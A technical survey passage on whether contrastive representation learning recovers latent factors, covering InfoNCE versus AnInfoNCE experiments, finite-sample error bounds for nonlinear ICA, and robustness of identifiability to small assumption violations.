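The factors underlying the photographs in CIFAR10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes) are unknown. Rusak and colleagues instead trained linear classifiers to detect from the representation whether a picture had undergone each of five edits, such as conversion to greyscale or a change in contrast. Guessing would score 50%, and a high score on this *augmentation readout* indicates that the representation has kept information about style. They used a separate linear classifier to measure how well the representation predicts the class.

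The table gives their main results, with the InfoNCE score first and the AnInfoNCE score second.

| Data | How the pairs arose | Class accuracy | Recovery | Measure of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Several augmentations | 90.9% → 88.4% | 57.7% → 80.5% | Mean augmentation readout |
| ImageNet | Several augmentations | 68.2% → 59.0% | 74.4% → 79.3% | Mean augmentation readout |
| MNIST | Several augmentations | 97% → 94% | 0.34 → 0.44 | Linear R² |
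| Causal3DIdent | Several augmentations | 100% → 84% | 0.51 → 0.65 | Nonlinear R² |
| Causal3DIdent | Colour changes only | 90% → 98% | 0.41 → 0.85 | Nonlinear R² |
| Causal3DIdent | Changes to the latent factors | 100% → 100% | 0.24 → 0.94 | Nonlinear R² |

With several augmentations, AnInfoNCE always kept more information but classified less accurately. The trade-off looks favourable on CIFAR10, where readout rose by 23 points and accuracy fell by 2.5. On ImageNet, readout rose by 5 points and accuracy fell by 9.

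Both photograph rows give results for the network's *backbone*, the part that practitioners keep after training. During training, a few more layers follow it, and the loss is computed from their output. The theorem applies only to that final output, where the ImageNet results are worse. Class accuracy there fell from 57.7% to 26.7%, while readout rose only from 53.0% to 57.1%.

The readout also measures recovery only indirectly, because detecting that an image's contrast was raised doesn't require knowing the lamp's position or the object's hue. The CIFAR10 result shows that the new loss discards less information, but it cannot show that the representation contains the factors of the scene, let alone one factor per coordinate.

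On Causal3DIdent, with pairs made by changing the latent factors, AnInfoNCE reached a nonlinear R² of 0.94 and classified perfectly, even though the images came from a finite set. Its linear R² was only 0.38, although the theorem guarantees linear recovery. The representation contains nearly all the information about the factors but encodes it nonlinearly. One likely reason is that the factors lie in a box while the outputs lie on a sphere, a mismatch that also lowered scores on 3DIdent.

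### Isolating the cause

The photograph experiments differ from the simulations in several ways, including the type of network, the number of outputs and the source of the pairs. Rusak and colleagues therefore returned to MNIST, kept the encoder and training procedure the same, and changed only how they made the views. When the views came from sampled factors, AnInfoNCE had a linear R² of 1 and they saw no trade-off between recovery and classification. With SimCLR's augmentations (without the colour changes, since the digits are grey), R² fell to 0.44 and the trade-off appeared. This is good evidence that augmentation is the main cause, but it does not show which property of augmented pairs is responsible.

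The shape of the partner distribution is one candidate. Rusak and colleagues trained another variational autoencoder on cropped and flipped digits, then plotted where many edited versions of one digit fell in its latent space. Along most dimensions, the versions did not follow the bell shape that the theorem assumes, and along some their distribution had two peaks. Flipping could easily produce two peaks, because a picture is either flipped or not. A weighted distance cannot represent them, because its score always falls as a candidate partner moves away from the original. This evidence is limited because the autoencoder's coordinates are not unique, and changing them can create or remove a peak.

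Simulations with known factors support the explanation. Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues drew the partners from a distribution with several peaks and a spread that depended on hidden circumstances. InfoNCE reached an R² of 0.52, AnInfoNCE reached 0.54, and one version of their own method, AdaSSL, reached 0.92. AdaSSL uses the two views to infer an extra variable that describes the change between them. For a car that may turn left or right, this variable could encode the turn, which leaves a single peak to predict.

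Their experiment on 3DIdent separates the effect of the pairs from that of the loss. With augmented pairs, InfoNCE had an R² of 0.34 and AnInfoNCE 0.37. With pairs that differed in some of the latent factors, both scored 0.82. Changing the pairs raised R² far more than learning the weights did, although the learned weights made individual coordinates correspond better to individual factors.

Augmentation also breaks the assumption about the overall distribution of the factors, because the encoder is trained on augmented images but used on unaugmented ones. Rusak and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the two apart, with about 99% accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet. In simulations, recovery of the factors worsened as the training and test distributions became easier to distinguish.

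### Choosing augmentations to separate factors

Using only one type of augmentation removes the trade-off on Causal3DIdent, as the colour-change row of the table shows. AnInfoNCE also beat InfoNCE on both class accuracy and R² with crops alone and with rotations alone, but its class accuracy stayed below 50%. Simplifying the augmentations doesn't solve the problem for photographs either, since training on CIFAR10 with colour changes alone lowered class accuracy from 90.9% to 48.6%.

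Rusak and colleagues suggest combining several sets of augmentations, each with its own loss and weights but a shared encoder. Two factors that vary equally under one set may vary differently under another. If the two factors in every pair vary differently under at least one set, all the factors can be recovered up to order and sign under their theory. In a simulation with two sets, this raised R² from 0.93 to 0.98. They note that it is unclear whether anyone can design such sets for real images.

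Smith varies the strength of the augmentations from picture to picture and records it. If the ratio of horizontal to vertical variation in position differs between pictures, no single rescaling can make the two equal in every picture, so mixed coordinates can be detected. Under a Gaussian model, factors whose variation responds differently to the recorded strengths are identifiable up to order, scale and offset. Factors with the same response remain mixed as a block.

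Smith tested this on dSprites, a set of simple two-dimensional shapes, using shifts and zooms. Varying their strengths raised the MCC for position and size from 0.84 to 0.93. The R² from the whole representation changed little, from 0.88 to 0.85, so the main effect was to separate information the representation already contained. At the highest level of variation, however, the MCC fell to 0.58. The method also requires edits that target known factors. Such edits are available for a shape's position but not for most of what varies in a photograph.

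### Recovering factors and predicting classes

A representation with more information can classify worse, partly because a linear classifier can use information only if it is encoded linearly. Suppose a class consists of the pictures in which hue and rotation are both above average or both below it. A perfect record of hue and rotation determines this class, but no linear classifier can identify it from that record. Recovering the factors up to a rotation of the factor space therefore guarantees good linear predictions only for quantities that are roughly linear in the factors.

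Discarding information may also help classification. If an encoder ignores colour and position, pictures of the same class lie closer together and are easier to separate from other classes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain SimCLR's success in this way, with class as the content that survives augmentation. Rusak and colleagues treat discarding colour as a defect, because other tasks may depend on colour. They connect this defect to the weaknesses of models built on CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. These models are poor at judging low-level visual detail and at linking attributes to the right objects.

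The two goals are still compatible, since AnInfoNCE achieved both on Causal3DIdent when the pairs came from changes to the latent factors. The trade-off therefore comes from training on combined augmentations, and a loss that modelled them better might reduce it. But practitioners chose these augmentations largely because they improve classification, so there is no reason to expect them to be good for recovering factors.

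High accuracy is also poor evidence of recovery. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that added information about image transformations to a classifier's representation, which the final layer did not use. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at 93.13% and no predictions changed, but the transformations became easier to detect from the representation. Two representations can therefore give identical predictions but differ in which factors they contain.

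## Guarantees that need infinite data and a global minimum

Even when paired pictures meet every assumption a theorem makes about the data, a real learner has only a finite sample and an optimiser that may stop short of the global minimum. Identifiability often goes by the name of an asymptotic guarantee, which suggests that enough data will eventually produce the promised encoder. That takes four separate properties:

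- Uniqueness: every minimiser of the population loss recovers the same factors, up to the stated ambiguities.
- Consistency: the encoder with the lowest loss on n examples approaches one of these minimisers as n grows.
- Rate: the error falls at a known speed, with known constants.
- Optimisation: training finds the encoder with the lowest loss on the n examples.

The earlier coin model, whose only parameter is the probability of heads, has all four properties. The observed share of heads converges to that probability. For a fair coin the typical error is 0.5/√n, or 0.005 after 10,000 tosses, and computing the share takes one division. Identifiability is only the uniqueness property, and for a neural encoder it implies none of the others. Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026) observe in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* that most work on recovering causally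 related factors has studied identifiability, while estimation has received less attention.

### An encoder that memorises its training pairs

The following example does not come from a published paper. Two views share one continuous factor, uniform between 0 and 1, and each view has its own continuous style. Theorem 3.2 is sound for a single content factor, so every smooth minimiser of the population loss outputs an invertible function of the content. The learner has N training pairs, and no picture occurs twice.

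For any ordering of the N training pairs, both encoders can map pair i to (i − ½)/N, because a smooth function can take any chosen values at finitely many distinct points. The two encoders then agree on every training pair, so the alignment term is zero. Their outputs form an even grid, which is as well spread as N points can be. The true content values fall at random and leave clumps and gaps, so these memorising encoders can have a lower training loss than encoders that recover the content.

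Of the N! possible orders, only two follow the content, one rising and one falling. If the order is random, two pictures with neighbouring outputs have unrelated content, and the correlation between output and content over 1,000 training pairs is typically about 0.03.

The encoders do badly on new pairs. Suppose each encoder gives a new picture roughly the same output as the most similar training picture. The two views in a pair differ in style, so their closest matches usually come from different training pairs, whose positions on the grid are unrelated. The average disagreement is then about 1/3, compared with zero in training. The population loss is far from its minimum, so the example does not contradict the theorem. But such encoders exist for every N, so collecting more data does not rule them out. Minimising the training loss can therefore give encoders far from the population minimiser,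 even though that minimiser is unique up to an invertible function.

Memorisation of this kind is at least easy to detect by comparing the loss on training pairs with the loss on new pairs. This comparison does not require knowing the true factors.

### Why the encoders have to be limited

Consistency requires a class of encoders small enough that the training loss is close to the population loss for all of them at once. If the two losses differ by at most η for every encoder in the class, the encoder with the lowest training loss has a population loss within 2η of the best in the class. The factor of two arises because the training loss can be off by η for each of the two encoders being compared.

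A low loss must also imply that the encoder is close to a minimiser. This holds if the class of encoders is compact and the loss does not jump upwards in the limit. Compactness means roughly that every sequence of encoders in the class has a subsequence converging to an encoder in the class. Without these conditions, a sequence of encoders could approach the minimum loss while staying far from every encoder that attains it.

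Limiting the slope of the encoder is a natural way to get both properties. If the shared factor were the only thing that varied, neighbouring pictures in a training set of 1,000 would be about 0.001 apart. An encoder that stored them in random order would change its output by about 1/3 between neighbours, which is a slope of more than 300 and would be ruled out by a limit of 10.

A slope limit is much less effective at preventing memorisation in higher dimensions. Among 250,000 pictures with ten independent, uniform factors, as in 3DIdent, even the two closest pictures are roughly 0.08 apart. An encoder whose output changes at most 12 times as fast as the factors could therefore store the whole collection in any order. An encoder that outputs one factor has a slope of 1, so a limit that prevents memorisation would have to be close to what the correct solution needs. Gradient descent may avoid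 memorising solutions without an explicit limit, but success then depends on the training procedure, and identifiability theorems make no assumptions about that procedure.

### Estimating the entropy term from a batch

The entropy term in Theorem 3.2 depends on the density of the encoder's outputs, and a finite batch has no density. Treating the batch itself as the distribution gives an entropy of minus infinity for every encoder, so training uses a substitute for the entropy term.

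For an observation x with true partner x⁺ and M false candidates x₁, …, x_M, InfoNCE is the average of

−s(x, x⁺)/τ + log[exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(x, xᵢ)/τ)],

where s is the similarity of two outputs and τ is the temperature. The first term rewards alignment. The sum over false candidates is large when many of them lie close to x. Divided by M, it is a kernel density estimate, a blurred estimate of how densely the outputs crowd around x, up to a constant factor. Entropy is minus the average log density, so lowering the logarithm of this sum raises an estimate of the entropy. The temperature sets the amount of blur.

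The detail a batch can resolve depends on its size and the number of outputs. The four-view simulation used batches of 4,096 examples. If that many points are uniform on a unit square, the typical distance from a location to the nearest point is 0.009. The image experiments of Yao and colleagues used batches of 128 and eight outputs. For 128 uniform points in an eight-dimensional cube, the typical distance is nearly half the side, so no estimate from a single batch could detect fine structure in the outputs.

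The Barlow Twins loss of those image experiments avoids estimating a density. It computes the correlation C_ij between output i of one view and output j of the other, and minimises

Σᵢ (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²,

where λ is a fixed weight. If the encoders agree and their outputs are jointly Gaussian with fixed variances, the entropy is highest when the outputs are uncorrelated, so this penalty and the entropy term favour the same solution. For other distributions they can disagree. Suppose the views share two independent factors c₁ and c₂, both uniform between 0 and 1, and both encoders output cos(πc₁) and cos(2πc₁). These outputs are aligned and uncorrelated, so the penalty is zero, but c₂ is lost. The second output is a function of the first, because cos 2a = 2cos²a − 1. The outputs therefore lie on a curve, and the theorem's loss is infinite. More data would not help here, because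 the substitute has minimisers that the original loss excludes.

Batches also add noise to the correlations. Two uncorrelated outputs typically have a sample correlation of about 1/√128, or 0.09, in a batch of 128. With eight outputs there are 56 off-diagonal correlations, and their squares add up to about 0.44 even when all the true correlations are zero. To keep this total constant, the batch size has to grow with the square of the number of outputs.

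### Batch size, dimension and training time

In simulations, Rusak and colleagues drew fresh pairs from the process their theory assumes, so the data were unlimited and the assumptions held. Recovery still failed in some settings. The linear R² fell as the number of factors rose. It also fell at higher concentrations, where the two members of a pair lie closer together. Larger batches countered both effects. With batches of 4,000 and a concentration of 75, the number of training steps needed to reach a given R² between 0.70 and 0.90 grew exponentially with the number of factors.

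They propose that this happens because the matching task becomes too easy. When partners are very close, the true partner is always the nearest candidate, so an encoder can pick it out without learning how the factors vary over longer distances. The table gives rough calculations for the assumed distribution of partners on a sphere.

| Factors | Concentration | Chance that a false candidate is closer than the true partner |
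|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 10 | 75 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 20 | 75 | 1 in 300 million |

With 4,000 false candidates, a typical observation has a fair chance of having a close competitor in the first row, but only about one observation in 75,000 has one in the last row. Most comparisons there involve candidates that are easy to reject, which give the optimiser little guidance.

The theorem behind these simulations holds for any number of false candidates, so a small batch does not change which encoders minimise the population loss, but it does make them harder to find. When factors in a single run had different concentrations, the encoder first learned those that varied least between partners. However, raising the concentration of all the factors together slowed learning.

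Image encoders usually have between 512 and 2,048 outputs, and Rusak and colleagues conclude that the usual batches are too small and training times too short to recover the latent factors well. This extrapolates a long way from their simulations, and the number of outputs may differ from the number of latent factors. They also acknowledge evidence that contrastive learning works on photographs even when the partner distributions of different pictures barely overlap, perhaps because of the network's architecture.

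One remedy is to use hard negatives, which are false candidates close to the observation. If hard negatives follow a distribution of the same form as the true partners but with lower concentrations, the loss is lowest when the learned weights equal the difference between the two sets of concentrations. With concentrations of 150 for true partners and 100 for hard negatives, the loss was lowest at a weight of 50, as predicted. Adding three hard negatives per observation while fine-tuning an encoder improved recovery.

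### Recognising an optimisation failure

An optimisation failure occurs when training ends at an encoder whose loss on the training data is above the minimum. When the true factors are known, one can look for this failure by comparing the trained encoder's loss with the loss of an encoder that outputs the true factors. Rusak and colleagues did this in a simulation with ten factors and found that the trained encoder's loss reached the reference value.

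A training loss above the reference shows that optimisation has failed. If the training loss is at or below the reference but recovery is poor, better optimisation is unlikely to help. In that case, a high loss on new data suggests memorisation, while a low one suggests that the population loss has other minimisers, perhaps because the assumptions are wrong. Nobody can compute the reference for photographs, so we cannot tell which of these failures produced a disappointing representation.

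### From infinite data to a finite sample

Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derived an error bound for one family of methods. An observation x = g(s) mixes D latent components, and the learner also sees an auxiliary variable u, such as the time segment of a recording or a noisy second view. The components are independent given u, so

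log p(s | u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ, u).

The learner trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u comes from another observation. The classifier's score is r(x, u) = Σᵢ φᵢ(hᵢ(x), u), where h is the encoder and the φᵢ are other networks.

A 2019 theorem by Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner covers the case of infinite data. It assumes that h is smooth and invertible, that the networks can represent any function, and that u affects the components in sufficiently varied ways. The last assumption means that at every point there are 2D + 1 values of u such that subtracting the first and second derivatives of the qᵢ at one value from those at each of the other 2D values gives 2D linearly independent vectors. Under these assumptions, every optimal encoder recovers the components up to their order and an invertible function of each.

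The proof uses the fact that the best classifier's score equals log p(x | u) − log p(x). Write y = h(x) for the learned outputs and v for the map from y to the true components. At the optimum,

Σᵢ φᵢ(yᵢ, u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(vᵢ(y), u) − log p(v(y)).

We differentiate with respect to two different outputs, y_j and y_k. The left side vanishes because each of its terms depends on only one output. The right side contains the products (∂vᵢ/∂y_j)(∂vᵢ/∂y_k) and the mixed derivatives ∂²vᵢ/∂y_j∂y_k, with coefficients that depend on u. Subtracting the equation for one value of u from those for the other 2D values removes the last term. This leaves 2D linear equations in 2D unknowns, and because u has varied effects, the only solution is zero. All the products are therefore zero, so each true component depends on a single output.

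With finite data the unknowns are only approximately zero. Lyu and Fu measure the remaining mixing by the length of the vector γ_jk of mixed derivatives ∂²vᵢ/∂y_j∂y_k. They argue that the components are separate when all these vectors are zero, but the vectors are also zero when s₁ = y₁ + y₂ and s₂ = y₁ − y₂, where both components depend on both outputs. Their proof bounds a vector with more entries, which also include the products. That vector is the better measure because it detects such mixing.

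The argument for finite samples has three parts:

1. The logistic loss curves upwards in the score r, so a classifier with nearly the best population loss has a score close to the ideal one on average. The curvature is guaranteed only while |r| stays below some limit α, and the guaranteed amount shrinks roughly as e^(−α).
2. A standard generalisation bound limits the excess population loss of the classifier with the lowest training loss. The limit depends on the complexity of the networks, the number of examples N, and the approximation error ν, which is the excess loss of the best classifier the networks can represent.
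3. A small error in r does not imply small errors in its derivatives, because the error could oscillate rapidly. They therefore assume that the fourth derivatives of the error have a fixed limit, and estimate each mixed derivative from four nearby points.

The third part needs a lot of data. If the mean squared error of the score is ε and the four points lie a distance t away in each direction, the error in the derivative is roughly √ε/t² + t², ignoring constants. A small t magnifies the error in the score, while a large t makes the approximation of the derivative less accurate. The best t gives an error proportional to ε^(1/4). Since ε shrinks only as N^(−1/2), the derivative error shrinks as N^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as much data. The main theorem bounds the squared length of the error, so its rate is N^(−1/4).

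This rate applies only while the approximation error ν is negligible. Since ν does not depend on N, more data cannot lower the bound past a level set by ν. A wider or deeper network reduces ν, but its added complexity raises the part of the bound that depends on N.

Lyu and Fu looked for this tension in simulations with two components and five time segments. The information shared between the network's outputs and the components, averaged over five trials, rose as the layers widened from 4 to 64 units, then fell at larger widths. In a two-view simulation, the decline began at 128 units with 5,000 examples and at 256 units with 10,000, so more data supported a larger network. On brain recordings, where the true components are unknown, the error in predicting whether a person's eyes were open showed a similar pattern. These results support the predicted tension but do not test the rate. The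 networks also used ReLU units, which lack the derivatives that the theorem requires.

The constants are the bigger obstacle to using the bound. The bound on the squared length contains a factor of about e^(α/2), and α grows with the product of the limits on the layers' weights. With two components, inputs of length at most 1, and three layers per network whose weight matrices have a norm of at most 2, which is small for a real network, α is about 107 and the factor is about 10²³. Bringing the bound below 1 would then take more than 10⁹⁰ examples, even ignoring the other constants.

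### A faster rate and its curvature assumption

A much better rate appears in a paper of April 2026 on the same problem. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, states that reaching an MCC of at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ takes a sample of size

n = C(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ),

where d is the number of components and C is a constant that depends on the problem. The quantity Δ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, between the components' distributions at any two values of the auxiliary variable. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and twice as many components take twice as much. Jiang also gives a lower bound of the same form.

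According to the proof, the excess loss falls as d/n, faster than the 1/√n of the older analysis, because the loss varies less from example to example near its minimum. The proof then assumes that the population loss rises at least quadratically with the encoder's distance from the best encoder, g*. An encoder with excess loss e is therefore at most about √e away from g*, and the MCC changes at most in proportion to that distance.

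Quadratic growth holds only in a neighbourhood of g*, so the proof must first show that the estimate lies there. In the main text, Jiang does this by applying the quadratic inequality to the estimate, which assumes the estimate is already in the neighbourhood. The argument therefore doesn't rule out an encoder far from g* with almost the same loss. In the usual version of the method, swapping two outputs gives such an encoder, but the swap doesn't lower the MCC. A distant encoder that mixes the components would be a serious problem.

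Jiang's claim that the curvature is at least Δ in every direction is also doubtful. If two components are Gaussian with variance 1 and u changes only their means, Δ is positive. But rotating the components gives another pair of Gaussians that are independent given u and have variance 1, with different means. If the learner does not know the means, both pairs fit the data equally well. The loss is therefore constant along the rotation, so its curvature there is zero, and no sample size guarantees a high MCC. The theorem of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner excludes this case because the second derivatives of the log densities here do not vary with u. A positive Δ is a weaker condition than the variety that theorem requires.

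Even at g*, the usual ambiguity is a problem. If a coordinate can stretch smoothly without changing the loss, the loss is also flat in that direction, unless the model fixes the scale. Jiang's definition of MCC is also a problem because it matches each output to its best component without requiring different outputs to match different components. A representation whose outputs all copy the first component would score 1.

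Jiang extends the result to stochastic gradient descent by assuming the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient norm is at least a positive constant times the excess loss. Any point with zero gradient is then a global minimum, so the extension applies only when there are no suboptimal local minima that could make optimisation fail. It does not show that training avoids such minima when they exist.

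The experimental evidence is inconclusive. Jiang's practical rule for an MCC of 0.90 is n ≈ 500d/Δ, which gives 5,000 examples for ten components and Δ = 1. Another experiment in the same paper used these values and reached an MCC between 0.35 and 0.47. The theory also predicted that the error would shrink by a factor of about 4.5 as n rose from 500 to 10,000, but in the best of 15 training configurations, the fitted trend was a decrease of 0.4%.

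Jiang attributes this gap to optimisation, but runs that started near the true solution still ended with an error above 0.5, and longer training made recovery worse. If longer training also lowered the loss, as it normally would, the gap is due more to the loss or the sample than to optimisation.

### Few environments and linear mixing

The strongest guarantee here applies to a much simpler, linear mixing function. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) assumes that X = BZ with no measurement noise, where X has p observed variables and Z has d causally related factors. The unknown matrix B has full column rank, and each of its columns describes the effect of one factor.

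The data come from several environments, each of which holds an unknown set of factors at zero. Suppose there are three factors and three environments, and each environment holds a different factor at zero. When factor 2 is held at zero, all the observations lie in the plane spanned by columns 1 and 3 of B. When factor 3 is held at zero, they lie in the plane spanned by columns 1 and 2. The two planes meet in a line, which gives column 1 up to scale. The dimensions of such intersections also show which factors each environment holds at zero.

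The method requires, for every ordered pair of factors, an environment that freezes the first and leaves the second free. By a classical result on sets that do not contain one another, five such environments are enough for 10 factors and nine are enough for 100. The number of environments grows only as log d, whereas intervening on one factor at a time requires a number proportional to d. The method also needs an environment without interventions, observed at two noise levels whose ratio differs between factors. Comparing the covariances at the two levels reveals the causal graph.

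With n examples in total, Lee and colleagues prove that the error in B, after rescaling its columns and dividing by √d, is at most of order

√(r log(pn)/n)

with probability at least 1 − 1/(pn), where r is the largest number of factors left free in any environment. The proof also needs the columns of B to be sufficiently distinct. Apart from the logarithm, halving the error takes four times as much data, compared with 16 times under the n^(−1/4) rate of an earlier result for interventions on single factors. The method recovers the causal graph exactly if the weakest causal effect exceeds a threshold of order d√(log(pn)/n).

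These estimates come from standard matrix computations rather than from training a network, so local minima are not a concern. The result establishes uniqueness, consistency and a convergence rate, and gives a practical way to compute the estimates, but it does not specify the constants.

The bound for B is probably far from tight under the stated assumptions. Without measurement noise, every observation lies in the subspace that the free factors span. If the factors are continuous, r observations from an environment determine that subspace exactly, and intersecting the subspaces from different environments gives the columns of B with no sampling error. Recovering the graph still requires estimating covariances.

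Real measurements contain noise, which removes this shortcut. Wu and colleagues do model noise, but they assume that the mixing is linear with orthogonal columns and that the causal graph and intervention targets are known. Noise also limits recovery no matter how large the sample is. If a factor has variance 1 and its measurement adds independent noise of variance 0.1, with both Gaussian, no estimate from that measurement can have an R² above 0.91, even when B is known perfectly.

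### How the bounds relate to the multi-view theorem

None of these results is a finite-sample version of Theorem 3.2, which allows nonlinear mixing, dependent factors and views that each lack some of the factors.

| Result | Mixing | Source of extra information | Error as n grows | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, Theorem 3.2 | Nonlinear | Views with identical shared factors | No rate | Infinite data and a global minimum |
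| Lyu and Fu | Nonlinear | Auxiliary variable | n^(−1/8), down to a floor | Components independent given the auxiliary variable |
| Jiang | Nonlinear | Auxiliary variable | n^(−1/2) | Curvature that the stated conditions do not ensure |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear, no noise | Environments with frozen factors | n^(−1/2), up to a logarithm | Interventions that hold factors constant |

The closest match is Lyu and Fu's two-view case, where the auxiliary variable u is a second view that must be a noisy version of the first. If the second view showed exactly the same factors, it would fully determine the components, and their distribution given u would have no density. The exact agreement that Theorem 3.2 relies on therefore breaks the assumptions of the bound. The earlier finite-sample analyses of multi-view and self-supervised methods that Lyu and Fu mention concern least-squares losses, which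 they consider easier to analyse.

A bound for Theorem 3.2 would have to control the error of the entropy estimate over a whole class of encoders. It would also have to show that an encoder with small excess loss nearly block-identifies the content, and deal with the folded solutions that remain even at zero loss.

None of the bounds is tight enough to set the sample size for a real image experiment. Lyu and Fu's constants are extremely large, Jiang's rule fails in Jiang's own simulations, and Lee and colleagues' result does not cover nonlinear mixing. An experimenter can instead train on increasing fractions of the data and measure the loss on new pairs. If that loss has stopped falling, more data of the same kind will probably not lower it much, but the loss curve cannot show whether the encoder has recovered the factors.

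## Whether small violations cause only small errors

An identifiability theorem applies only to processes that meet its conditions exactly, so it does not establish what happens when a condition is nearly true. The best encoder might then be slightly or completely wrong, and more data would not correct it.

Let δ measure how far the true process is from one that satisfies the theorem's assumptions, and let E(δ) be the largest recovery error, beyond the permitted ambiguities, among all processes within that distance. By the theorem, E(0) = 0. Recovery is *robust* to this kind of misspecification if E(δ) shrinks to zero with δ, and *brittle* if E(δ) stays large for every positive δ. The rate also matters, because if E(δ) = 1,000δ, then δ must be below 0.0001 to guarantee an error below 0.1.

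### Function classes that can imitate anything

Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, argue that some identifiability theorems are brittle. Their argument has three premises about a class F of mixing functions:

1. If the mixing function belongs to F, the data determine it up to harmless ambiguities.
2. If the mixing function can be any continuous injective function (one that never sends two inputs to the same output), the data do not determine it. A function f in F then has a rival f′ that gives the same distribution of observations but a scrambled representation.
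3. Functions in F can approximate every continuous injective function as closely as one likes.

By the third premise, some sequence of functions in F approaches the rival f′. The theorem guarantees that each can be distinguished from f, because they all belong to F. But their distributions of observations approach the one that f produces, so for any amount of data, some function in the sequence has a distribution too close to f's to tell apart. The third premise also implies that every continuous injective function is "almost in F", so describing a mixing function that way is meaningless.

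For example, an earlier theorem identifies Gaussian factors up to an affine map when the mixing function is piecewise affine. Suppose there are two Gaussian factors and the mixing function is the identity. We can build a piecewise affine alternative from the radius-dependent twist by dividing the plane into small triangles and, on each one, using the affine function that matches the twist at the corners. The theorem implies that this alternative and the identity give different output distributions. But as the triangles shrink, the alternative's values and slopes approach those of the twist. Since the twist leaves the Gaussian unchanged, the alternative's output distribution approaches the original Gaussian.

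Suppose the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event differ by at most 10⁻⁷. For events defined on 250,000 independent observations, the probabilities differ by at most 0.025. If both distributions are equally likely beforehand, no test can identify which one generated the data more than about 51% of the time.

The proof of that theorem relies on Gaussian densities being analytic, which helps explain the brittleness. Buchholz and Schölkopf point out that we can infer almost nothing about a merely smooth function from its values on a small interval, yet we can hardly distinguish smooth functions from analytic ones using data.

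They illustrate the problem with a small variational autoencoder. Their twist turns points by up to about 105 degrees and leaves everything outside the unit circle fixed, so it moves about 39% of the Gaussian points. They trained a ReLU network to imitate this twist and used it as the true mixing function to generate data. They then started the autoencoder at the correct solution, with this network as the decoder and its approximate inverse as the encoder. Training moved the autoencoder away from that solution to an orthogonal transformation of the data, which leaves the factors twisted.

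This shows that a correct solution can be unstable under training even when a theorem guarantees its uniqueness. It is unclear how much of the drift comes from a weak signal in the data, because the loss of a variational autoencoder could also have moved the network. Buchholz and Schölkopf note from earlier work that this loss favours decoders that stretch space along perpendicular directions.

Real networks have a limited number of affine pieces, so they cannot approximate everything. The third premise therefore fails when that limit is fixed, but the smallest difference to be detected may still be far too small for a data set to reveal. A tight limit would make the difference detectable, but it would also exclude many realistic mixing functions.

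### Mixing that nearly preserves distances

Buchholz and Schölkopf's positive result concerns mixing functions close to a *local isometry*, a map that preserves small distances. A map f is a local isometry if Df(s)ᵀDf(s) = I at every point s, where Df(s) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at s. A small step in hue and an equally long step in rotation then change the picture by equal amounts, in perpendicular directions.

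The twist preserves density and area but not distance. At distance 1 from the origin, the version with α(r) = (π/2)r² stretches small steps by a factor of 3.4 in one direction and shrinks them to 0.29 of their length in another. A learning method that favors distance-preserving maps would therefore disfavor the twist.

To measure the departure from a local isometry, let the *singular values* σ₁, …, σ_d of a matrix be the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. For a matrix A that does not reverse orientation, the distance to the nearest rotation satisfies

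dist(A)² = Σᵢ (σᵢ − 1)².

When the observations have as many dimensions as the factors, the departure Θ is defined by

Θᵖ = ∫ [dist(Df(s))ᵖ + dist(Df(s)⁻¹)ᵖ] ds,

where the integral runs over the range of the factors and p > 1 is a fixed exponent. Θ is zero for a local isometry. It is an average, so it can be small even if f distorts a small region badly.

A small Θ means that f is close to a rotation near each point, but that rotation could vary from point to point. A theorem from elasticity theory limits this variation. Two parts of a sheet cannot turn by different angles unless the material between them stretches, so a map with little local stretching is close to a single rigid motion overall.

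Recovery then takes three steps:

1. Among all models that reproduce the distribution of observations, choose the mixing function g whose inverse is closest to a local isometry. A rule like this is necessary because many spurious models fit equally well. The true f is one of the candidates, so the inverse of g is at least as close to an isometry as the inverse of f.
2. Apply the elasticity theorem to g⁻¹ ∘ f. It gives g⁻¹(f(s)) = As + b + h(s), where A is a rotation, b is a constant, and the average size of the nonlinear remainder h is at most a constant times Θ.
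3. Apply linear ICA to remove the rotation.

The result is that, for sufficiently small Θ,

MCC ≥ 1 − CΘ²,

where C does not depend on f. Halving the departure from isometry therefore cuts the guaranteed shortfall to a quarter. The square appears because small uncorrelated errors barely affect a correlation. If an output equals a factor plus an uncorrelated error a tenth as large, their correlation is still 0.995.

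The theorem requires independent, non-Gaussian factors with a bounded, connected range and a density that stays away from zero and infinity. Connectedness is essential, so the theorem does not cover discrete factors such as object shape. If the factors occupy one region for teapots and a separate one for hares, a map can leave the first region unchanged and rotate the second by 180 degrees. This map preserves all small distances, but no single rigid motion matches it on both regions.

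Some mathematical evidence suggests that the map from factors to high-dimensional observations is often close to isometric. Buchholz and Schölkopf show that, for a suitably scaled random smooth function of d factors with D independent outputs, the expected squared distance to a rotation is at most (d² + d)/D. With ten factors and the 12,288 values of a small colour picture, the typical distance is below 0.1. But neighbouring pixels change together, so a real picture behaves like a function with far fewer independent outputs.

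The numerical test covers only the ICA step. It used five factors, a million samples and a search started at the true solution, and the error grew with the nonlinearity roughly as predicted. The first step, choosing the most isometric model, is harder because it is a non-convex problem, and the theorem does not provide an algorithm for it.

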